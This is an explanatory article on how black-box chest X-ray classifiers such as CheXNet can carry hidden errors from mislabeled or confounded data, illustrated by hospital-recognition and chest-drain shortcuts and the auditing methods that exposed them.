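# Black-box clinical AI and errors that go unnoticed in use

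## How an X-ray classifier learns and why its errors can stay hidden

A black box is a model whose outputs people can see but whose steps from input to output they cannot follow. Many programs that read medical images are black boxes. They are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings a computer has adjusted using thousands of example images, and no programmer wrote the rules they apply. Such a program can be very accurate and still make errors that its users cannot notice.

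A hospital might install a tool for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays that was trained on bad data. Perhaps many of the films labeled "pneumonia" showed healthy lungs, or most of the pneumonia films came from one ward with its own X-ray machine. When the tool gives a film a score of 0.87, the doctor can't tell whether the score comes from a shadow in the lung or a quirk of the machine. The score usually agrees with what the doctor would have thought anyway. The hospital discovers the fault only after long use, when someone happens to count the missed cases, or never discovers it.

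### From labeled films to a score

CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from Stanford, is a good worked example because its developers, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, published each step in *CheXNet* (2017). They started with ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each film has labels for up to 14 findings. The team treated films labeled with pneumonia as positive examples and all others as negative. They used 98,637 films for training, 6,351 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 420 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one group, because the network might otherwise score well by recognizing patients from its training films.

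The network takes in a film shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 121 layers of calculation and produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of pneumonia. A formula called the loss then measures how far *p* lies from the label *y*, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise:

$$L = -w_+\,y\,\log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\,\log(1-p)$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ make each of the rare positive films count for more. Without these weights, a film labeled pneumonia has a loss of 0.11 if the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. After every batch of 16 films, an algorithm adjusts the network's settings slightly to lower the loss. The team repeated this over the whole training set many times and kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation films.

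The *y* in the formula is the film's label, which may not match whether the patient has the disease, so a healthy film labeled pneumonia pushes the network toward calling similar films pneumonia. Because nothing in the formula refers to lungs, the network can also use any feature of the image that lowers the loss, whether or not a radiologist would accept it as evidence.

The finished network gives a score, but a hospital usually needs a decision, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the tool flags the film. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, chose theirs using validation films. In breast screening, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tied the threshold to the cancer detection rate of radiologists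 reading in pairs.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 films, 50 of them from patients with pneumonia, after the tool has applied its threshold.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased: 40 of 135, or 30%. The tool correctly passes 90% of the healthy films, but there are so many more of them that seven in ten alarms are false. On a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same model would flag 160 of them along with 80 healthy people, raising its positive predictive value to 67%. Developers can calculate this value for settings other than their own test set.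 *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, for example, reports it for lower rates of disease.

The third common measure, AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The 1,000 films contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the diseased film had the higher score in 42,750 of them. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, preferred AUC for comparing models because it does not change just because disease is more or less common. But as Rafferty and Rajan point out, AUC does not account for the threshold a hospital will use or the unequal harms of different mistakes. A missed pneumonia can delay life-saving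 treatment, while a false alarm may mean unnecessary antibiotics.

All of these figures depend on someone having sorted the films into the two columns. Fytas and colleagues tested how much this sorting matters. Two consultant radiologists labeled 650 chest films from Cambridge without seeing the written reports, and separately labeled the reports without seeing the films. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed the models' scores and their ranking. For some findings, the model that scored best against one set failed against the other.

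### Three reasons a model is opaque

The article *How the machine thinks*, on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. All three can affect a hospital tool, and they have different remedies. If a vendor keeps the design secret, a contract or a regulator can force disclosure. If doctors lack the training to read a technical description, someone can teach them or explain it in plain language. The third source is harder to address, because even experts with access to a model's design can't get a list of reasons for its output by inspecting it. The CheXNet team had the relevant expertise and published their architecture, loss function and training data, but their 121-layer network still has this problem.

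Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* that mistakes from mislabeled or incomplete training data become very difficult to find without an understanding of how a model reaches its predictions. They add that even a known failure can be impossible to trace to its cause.

Researchers have two broad responses to black-box models. One is post hoc explanation, which uses a second method to explain the model's output afterwards. CheXNet's heat map, for example, colors the parts of the film that weighed most in the score. The other is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its actual rules or curves. Whether medicine should insist on such models is disputed.

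### Bad data: the case of wrong labels

"Bad data" covers at least four faults: wrong labels, confounded data, missing patient groups and a badly chosen target. Wrong labels are the easiest to picture, and the dataset used to train CheXNet is a well-documented example.

Software labeled the 112,120 films in ChestX-ray14 by searching the radiologists' written reports for disease names, and nobody looked through the films to label them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) described the method in *ChestX-ray8*, the first version of the dataset. They wrote grammatical rules to discard negated findings, so that "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" would yield three absences and no diseases. They tested the method on 2,435 reports from another public collection, which human annotators had already coded, and found an overall positive predictive value of 0.90. This tested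 whether the software extracted findings correctly from the reports, but not whether the reports described everything on the films.

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist by training, checked the labels against the images in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). Oakden-Rayner drew 50 films at random from each of 15 label classes and judged only whether each film showed the finding on its label. A permissive rule accepted any film that could plausibly show the finding, while a stricter rule was closer to normal clinical practice. The table gives the share of labels judged correct for eight of the classes, beside the NIH team's own figure from the reports.

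| Label | Films, permissive rule | Films, clinical rule | NIH check on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 26% | none |
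| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |

In 86% of the films in the emphysema row, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, rather than the lung disease. The software had labelled them by matching the word "emphysema". Other gaps come from how radiologists write. A report may read only "no change compared to previous", or omit a finding the referring doctor already knows about, so even flawless text mining would give incomplete labels.

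One person read the images, which had far fewer shades of gray than the originals, without the patients' histories. Fifty films per class leaves a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way for values near the middle, so the pneumonia labels may be no worse than the NIH figure. The drops for emphysema and cardiomegaly are too large to be due to chance. The review measured only labels that were present, not findings that the software had missed, though Oakden-Rayner noticed many missed hernias. Users of the dataset had little warning of these problems. Oakden-Rayner (2021) notes in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that the documentation put the expected accuracy of the labels above 90%.

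Wrong labels do not always ruin a model. Four radiologists relabeled CheXNet's 420 test films, and the developers scored agreement with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Rajpurkar and colleagues report 0.435 for the network and an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. The original text-mined labels scored only 0.288 against the radiologists' relabeling, according to Oakden-Rayner. So the network appears to have done better than the labels it learned from, plausibly because random errors partly cancel out over many thousands of films. Systematic errors, such as the emphysema mix-up, do not cancel out.

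The problem extends beyond one dataset and beyond 2017. Rafferty and Rajan show an example from MIMIC-CXR, a large Boston collection, in which a different labeling program marked a film as pneumonia even though its report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". According to the 2026 data paper *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, the big public collections still take their labels mainly from reports.

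### Bad data with correct labels

The other three faults can occur even when every label is right. Data are confounded when some factor, such as the hospital, is linked to both the image and the label. A model can then learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, like the marker a hospital puts on its films. One pneumonia model learned to recognize the hospital. Films contain many possible shortcuts. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of the public datasets a film came from, and it did so almost perfectly. Many intensive-care films also show breathing tubes and chest drains, which indicate how sick a patient is without showing the disease.

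Some patient groups can be missing or nearly missing from the data. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single hospital and leans toward the critically ill, while CheXpert, another widely used collection, comes entirely from Stanford. When Rafferty and Rajan broke results down by age and sex, their models did worse on the groups with fewer films. A large number of films can also give a misleading impression of how many patients a collection covers. In ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner counted 151 people, half a percent of the total, who had more than 50 films each and supplied a tenth of the collection. A group can also be present in the data without a label of its own. An average score conceals how well a model does on such a hidden subgroup.

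A badly chosen target is a different kind of mistake, because the data can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Quinn and colleagues describe an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had historically received less care and so had cost less, which meant that even accurate cost records led the algorithm to falsely predict that they needed fewer resources than white patients.

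### When an error stays hidden

Bad data alone do not hide an error. Testing has to miss it, and then daily use has to miss it as well.

Testing misses a fault in the training data when the test data share it. The CheXNet paper also reports results for a version covering all 14 findings, tested on held-out films with the dataset's own text-mined labels. Its best AUC was for emphysema, at 0.937. If Oakden-Rayner's sample is representative, most of the "emphysema" films behind that figure showed air under the skin. The network had learned to reproduce the label well, but the score doesn't show how well it would find the lung disease. Testing on films from other hospitals is a stronger check, since a shortcut peculiar to one hospital should stop working elsewhere. But Oakden-Rayner warns that external datasets often have labels made in the same way, so this test can miss the same mistake.

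Errors stay hidden more easily in use when they are rare or scattered. Suppose the invented tool's real sensitivity is 60%, not the 80% its developers measured. If 50 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, the tool misses 20 cases instead of 10. If those films are split evenly among 20 doctors, each doctor has an average of one missed case instead of half a case. No doctor can detect that difference from experience. Somebody might notice if the misses all fell in one week or on one ward.

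Clinicians may also learn the true diagnosis late or never. A false alarm prompts someone to look again, but an X-ray the tool wrongly marks as clear may not be rechecked, and the patient may turn up weeks later at another hospital. Sometimes acting on a wrong prediction makes it look correct. Quinn and colleagues describe a model that wrongly rates treatment as futile. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patient does badly, and the prediction looks correct in the record.

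Finally, the errors stay hidden only if nobody compares the tool's outputs with patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital, the tool missed 20 cases where the developers' figures implied about 10. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, so a single count over those 1,000 films would expose the fault that 20 doctors could not see. To make that count, someone has to keep the tool's scores and obtain a later diagnosis for the patients it passed as well as those it flagged.

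## The pneumonia model that recognized the hospital

CheXNet's developers tested it only on films from the NIH, which had also supplied its training data. A year later Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the network and tested it on films from other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had tested X-ray networks this way, and *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) still dates the evidence of accuracy lost between hospitals to their work. The team simulated a screening task on archived films and no clinic used the rebuilt model, so no patient was harmed, but the paper gives enough figures to trace how a test can produce a score that the model would not reach at any single hospital.

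### Three hospital systems with very different amounts of pneumonia

The team gathered 158,323 frontal chest films from three sources.

| Source | Films | Labeled pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the patients. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana film came from an outpatient. Another part comes from the labels, which Mount Sinai's films lacked, so the team labeled 405 written reports by hand and trained a program on them to label the rest. The program counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. In a test on 122 reports, it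 caught 34 of the 41 that mentioned pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81, according to the preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

Whatever the mix of causes, the hospital had become a confounder. A network that could tell a Mount Sinai film from an NIH film would have a great deal of information about the label without analyzing the lungs.

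The team trained one version of the network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing and kept all the Indiana films as an external test. The table gives the AUC for every combination.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
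| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model in the bottom row, trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, scored 0.931 only when the test mixed the two hospitals' films. A developer with films from both would naturally have reported that figure. Tested on each hospital separately, the model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so its 0.815 at Indiana doesn't suggest that Indiana's films were unfamiliar or difficult. Training on both hospitals' films barely changed the model's performance at either one, from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at the NIH.

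The team set the threshold separately for each test so that the model would catch about 95% of the pneumonia films. At those thresholds, the model trained on films from both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia in the mixed test, 55% in the test on Mount Sinai films alone, and 77% in the test on NIH films alone. A hospital that planned its staffing around the mixed test would face two to three times as many false alarms as it expected.

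Only three of the five comparisons between an internal and an external test showed a clear drop in accuracy. The other two, for the NIH and Mount Sinai models at Indiana, showed no statistically significant difference. But Indiana had just 39 pneumonia films, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either a serious loss of accuracy or none.

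### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

Imagine a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. In working out its AUC, a tied pair counts as half. Let *p* be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai and *q* the share of non-pneumonia films that come from the NIH. The rule ranks a random pair correctly when the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which happens with probability *pq*. When both films come from the same hospital they tie. So:

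$$\text{AUC} = pq + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big] = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The counts in the first table give:

$$p = \frac{14{,}515}{14{,}515 + 1{,}353} = 0.915 \qquad q = \frac{110{,}767}{110{,}767 + 27{,}881} = 0.799$$

The AUC is therefore about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test films, where the mix differed slightly. They added this check only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. A rule that used no information from the lungs scored higher than any version of the network did within a single hospital.

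About 75% of the possible pairs in the mixed data match a film from one hospital with a film from the other, and these are the pairs in which knowing the hospital helps. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall.

This doesn't yet prove that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and their pneumonia may have been easier to tell from the healthier chests at the NIH. The version trained only on Mount Sinai films couldn't have learned that NIH films rarely carry the pneumonia label, yet by the same calculation it ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. This suggests that real differences between the patients could account for some of the 98%.

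### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

To separate the two explanations, the team built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The team trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out films with the same split and on the Indiana films. The table also shows the score the hospital-only rule would get in each group, calculated with the formula above.

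| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the network scored almost the same internally and at Indiana. Its internal score rose as the imbalance grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Mount Sinai's sicker patients can't fully explain this, because the internal AUC still climbed from 0.739 to 0.849 when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from the NIH. That rise was smaller than when Mount Sinai had most of the cases, so the patients may have contributed something, but the network was clearly using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

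None of the internal gain carried over to Indiana, where scores fell as the imbalance grew. That would make sense if the network had relied less on the appearance of the lungs. The evidence for the fall is weaker, because it again depends on 39 films. The interval around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one around 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819).

The experiment also suggests an easy safeguard. Anyone who pools films from several hospitals can report the AUC for each hospital and compare the pooled AUC with that of the hospital-only rule. Neither step requires knowing how the network works internally. Testing the model at an outside hospital also helps, as it did here, but it can miss a shortcut that works there too. This problem came up again with models for COVID-19.

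### How a network can tell where a film was taken

The shortcut requires the network to recognize the hospital from the film. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of each film, to find out how easy that is. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 737 of 771 Indiana films.

Another network could tell departments apart within a single hospital. It sorted Mount Sinai's portable films into those from the inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, without a mistake on 6,254 test films. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archived Fujifilm images had inverted colors, so air looked white, and they carried distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1%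 against 32.8%. A hospital that trains a model entirely on its own films can therefore have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The team then made activation maps, a form of heat map, to see which parts of a film identified the hospital. The network's last image-processing layer divides a film into a grid of 49 squares, and the team calculated how strongly each square, taken alone, indicated the correct hospital. The corners contributed most, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Much of the rest of the film also identified the hospital. Across 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 squares each identified the NIH with at least 95% probability, and no film had fewer than 21 such squares.

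Cropping out the marker would therefore not solve the problem. The maps alone leave some doubt, because each square in a late layer also draws on the film around it, so a token in the corner could affect nearby squares. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, removed most of that doubt. They cropped each film to the lungs, covered the top two corners with black patches, and trained networks to identify which of four public collections the film came from. The best network was still right 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

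The researchers then blacked out everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels, and the network still identified a film's source with 99.0% accuracy. With only the outlines of the organs, accuracy was 88.6%, perhaps because the collections differ in how much of the frame the lungs fill. When the researchers scrambled all the pixels in the cropped films, leaving only the mix of light and dark values, the network still reached an F1 of 62.5%. They concluded that brightness and fine texture give most of the information about a film's origin. A radiologist looking for suspicious markers would not find such a cue.

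The heat maps in the 2018 study were for the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show which cues the pneumonia network used. The engineered groups show that the pneumonia network used something about the hospital, but not what it was. The team found the fault by comparing scores between hospitals and made the maps later to investigate it. Other researchers have planted faults to test whether a heat map would expose a shortcut to someone who did not already suspect it.

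### Whether newer models still encode the site

Networks trained in 2025 and 2026 recognize the source of a film about as well as the 2018 one did. Rafferty and Rajan's network, which sorted films by collection, had an average sensitivity of 98.5%, with a low of 89.7% for Stanford's CheXpert. Some of this success may come from recognizing how the files were prepared rather than which X-ray machine was used, because each collection's publishers shrank and adjusted the images in their own way. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) therefore avoids treating source labels taken from metadata as true hospital labels. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department are better evidence, since both sets of films came from one hospital's archive.

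A network can pick up such cues even when it is not trained to name the source. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, trained a small network on NIH and Stanford films without disease or hospital labels. They then froze it and fitted a simple classifier to predict each film's source from the numbers the network computed. The classifier was right 98.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they retrained the network with a penalty for making the source recognizable, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 85.0%. They suggest that a stronger penalty could also erase signs of disease, because disease and hospital are linked in the data.

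The large general-purpose networks that developers now adapt to many medical tasks may have a related weakness. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which films each model treated as most similar to a given film. Agreement between two models depended more on the film's source collection and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. This is indirect evidence that a film's origin strongly affects how these models represent it. The comparison did not test whether a diagnostic tool built on these models would use the origin as a shortcut.

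A network can harmlessly encode which hospital an X-ray came from if the hospital doesn't predict the disease, as in the balanced group of the 2018 experiment. In today's public collections, the hospital does predict the disease. In the subsets that Rafferty and Rajan prepared, pneumonia made up 9.0% of the labels from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and 1.9% of those from the NIH. A developer who pooled the two without correcting for this difference would recreate a milder version of the imbalance between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

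Scores still fall when models are tested on films from other hospitals, sometimes much further than in 2018. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, trained on the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, had an average AUC of 0.879 across six labels on Boston films and between 0.478 and 0.501 on the other three collections, no better than guessing. Drops that large probably have several causes, including differences in labeling and image preparation. The same design trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, fell from 0.944 on PadChest films to 0.814 on NIH films.

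Some developers still publish without the checks that would reveal a shortcut. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* describes a model built with Google's automated machine-learning service and tested only internally. The paper cites the 2018 study and acknowledges that the team did not systematically screen the films for side markers, embedded text or other cues that might reveal the label. The team could not make heat maps because the retained records from the proprietary system lacked the necessary information. The model misclassified eight cases, but the team had not kept its individual outputs for them, so no one can check those errors for a pattern.

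## The collapsed-lung model that recognized the treatment

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal without treatment. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube stands out on an X-ray, while a small pneumothorax can be so faint that radiologists often miss it. Doctors also take more X-rays once the drain is in, so many of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in a hospital's archive show patients who have already been treated.

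A network trained on such films can lower its loss by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Drains look much the same everywhere, unlike the markers that differ between hospitals, so this shortcut can keep working when developers test the network at another hospital.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They used a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH films and made public. The model did best on patients who already had a drain and worst on those still in danger. The sensitivities below come from a longer version of the paper with the same title, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020).

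| | All pneumothorax films | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity, when the tool flags half of the films without pneumothorax | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | not given | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The network missed 15% of the untreated cases and only 1% of the treated ones, even with a threshold loose enough to raise a false alarm on half of the films. The gap in positive predictive value is harder to interpret, because pneumothorax is more common among patients with drains.

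The paper calls the general problem hidden stratification. The NIH collection has a label for pneumothorax but none for untreated pneumothorax, so nobody had calculated a separate score for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

### How the average hid the failure

If a share *s* of the pneumothorax films show a drain, then the same share of the pairs that make up the AUC involve a treated patient, and the overall score is a weighted average:

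$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = s \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-s)\cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax films in their test set showed a drain, so treated patients count four times as much as untreated ones in the overall AUC. If the network had guessed at random on every untreated patient, its overall AUC would still have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85, which would alarm few developers who had hoped for 0.87.

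The published figures are not quite consistent, though. With an 80% share, the formula gives an overall AUC of 0.91, not 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit much better and would also match the sensitivities in the table. Later counts are also below 80%. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, list drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax films in the NIH test set, or 63%. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found them in fewer than half of a larger set of pneumothorax films from the same collection, and warn that counts differ significantly between studies. At 63%, random guessing on untreated patients would have lowered the overall AUC to 0.78, which someone might have questioned, but the real score of 0.77 on those patients would still have been hard to spot from the average.

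This could happen even if the test set simply reflected the mix of pneumothorax films that hospitals take, as the 2020 paper points out. But a hospital would install such a tool to catch collapsed lungs in patients nobody had diagnosed yet, and those patients rarely have drains. How long the hospital took to discover the weakness would depend on what it checked after installation.

### How a radiologist found the fault

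A radiologist discovered the problem by reviewing films the network had wrongly flagged or wrongly passed. Many of the missed pneumothorax cases were patients without drains. Oakden-Rayner then labeled the pneumothorax films in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so the team could score the network separately on each group.

For the review, the radiologist needed the films, the network's answers and the correct answers, but no account of the network's reasoning. The radiologist also had to know that a drain means someone has already treated the patient. A reviewer who didn't know this might have noticed the drains without realizing that they mattered.

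This method, which the researchers call error auditing, can find problems that nobody predicted. It also saves labor, because the team only has to label the subgroups that look suspicious. But it depends on a person seeing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, say it is limited to fairly large effects that show up within the number of images a person can read. A rare and dangerous form of a disease might account for only two or three of the misread images, and the reviewer could easily attribute them to chance.

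Oakden-Rayner continued this approach in a doctoral thesis (2022), which includes a paper on "the medical algorithmic audit" and another that audits a system for finding hip fractures in emergency patients.

### Labeling the subgroups in advance

A team can also decide beforehand which subgroups matter, label them in the test set and report a score for each. The researchers call this schema completion. They tried it on a hip-fracture network from the Royal Adelaide Hospital that had an AUC of 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. Oakden-Rayner labeled the fractures by location and by how visible they were.

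| Fractures | Share of all fractures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.981 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | 0.911 |
| Subtle | 6% | 0.900 |
| Moderately displaced | 30% | 1.000 |
| Severely displaced | 36% | 0.996 |

The network missed about one in ten of the subtle fractures and almost none of the obvious ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but, based on the miss rates, about 60% of the misses. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not, so a team that compared only AUCs would have had little reason to worry. The subtle group had only 38 fractures, so its miss rate is uncertain.

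The network had no treatment to recognize in this example, but it did worse on fractures that were rare or hard to see. The team tested the effect of rarity separately on a standard collection of everyday photographs, where they could control the number of examples of each kind. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphin images from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole, the figure a developer would normally look at, fell by only 4 points.

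A network can do better on a rare finding than on a common one. The team also trained a network to sort X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal, using a public collection called MURA. Metal implants appeared in 11% of the abnormal films, yet the network's AUC for them was 0.98, because metal is bright on an X-ray. Its AUC for worn joints, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal films, was 0.76. Joint wear looks subtle on an X-ray, and the original radiologists had marked only 60% of the affected films as abnormal. The researchers doubt that this failure would harm anyone, since worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

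Labeling subgroups in advance works well when experts already know which ones are at risk. They can agree on definitions before anyone sees the results, and every developer can report the same subgroups. But this approach misses subgroups that nobody has thought of, and a new treatment can make an old list incomplete. The lists can also become unmanageable. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin-disease collection with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out important visual differences, such as whether someone had drawn on the skin with a marker.

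They suggest testing only the subgroups that are both medically dangerous and likely to be difficult for a model. Professional bodies would list these subgroups, and regulators would ask for the model's scores on them. The maker of a pneumothorax detector, for example, would have to show how well it works on patients without chest tubes. If an audit later found an unexpected subgroup, the professional body would add it to the list.

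### Clustering the network's internal features

The team's remaining method, which they call algorithmic measurement, uses a computer for the first search. Just before a network scores a film, it converts the film into a long list of numbers, called internal features. The network tends to treat films with similar features alike. The researchers used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort the pneumothorax films into two to five clusters by these features. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few.

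Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, a difference that would be hard to miss. The same procedure failed on MURA, where metal implants appeared in 29% of the films in one cluster and 26% in the other, and worn joints in 12% and 8%. A reviewer comparing those clusters would have learned almost nothing about where the network was weak.

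Clustering doesn't require a list of suspected subgroups and can cover more films than a person can read, but someone still has to look at the clusters and work out what the films in each have in common. Clustering also can't separate two kinds of patient that the network represents in nearly the same way, however different they are medically. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, later proposed a framework for improving models on subgroups that nobody has identified beforehand.

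Olesen and colleagues developed a more refined clustering method and tested it on the NIH films and Stanford's CheXpert. It detected the drains again, which was a useful check because they already knew about that shortcut. It also revealed one they hadn't known about, in networks trained to detect atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). They labeled 100 films from each of four clusters and found that the clusters differed in how often heart-monitor wires appeared. Among films without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the cluster where the network did worst and 10% of the cluster where it did best. Among films with atelectasis the pattern was reversed, with wires in 50% of the worst cluster and 99% of the best.

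### Did the network use the drain, or were the untreated cases harder?

Doctors are more likely to put a drain in a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the gap may be wider because untreated cases are fainter.

Repeating the experiment elsewhere doesn't settle this question, but it shows that the gap was not peculiar to one network. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert and had two data science students label the drains. The networks' AUC for pneumothorax was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The same networks had a wider gap on NIH films, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 films to 24,000 raised all of these scores but barely narrowed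 the gap, from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH films.

Better evidence comes from patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If the network responds only to the lung, the drain should not raise their scores. Olesen and colleagues had drain labels for CheXpert patients with and without pneumothorax, and found that films with drains scored higher in both groups. An even more direct test would be to edit the drain out of a film and see whether the score drops.

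In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network on CheXpert films chosen so that 75% of those with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. The network's AUC was 0.995 when it had to tell patients with both pneumothorax and a drain from patients with neither. Its AUC was 0.226 when it had to tell patients with untreated pneumothorax from patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, which means it gave the patient with only a drain the higher score in 77% of the pairs. Harder cases alone could lower an AUC to 0.5, but not that far below it.

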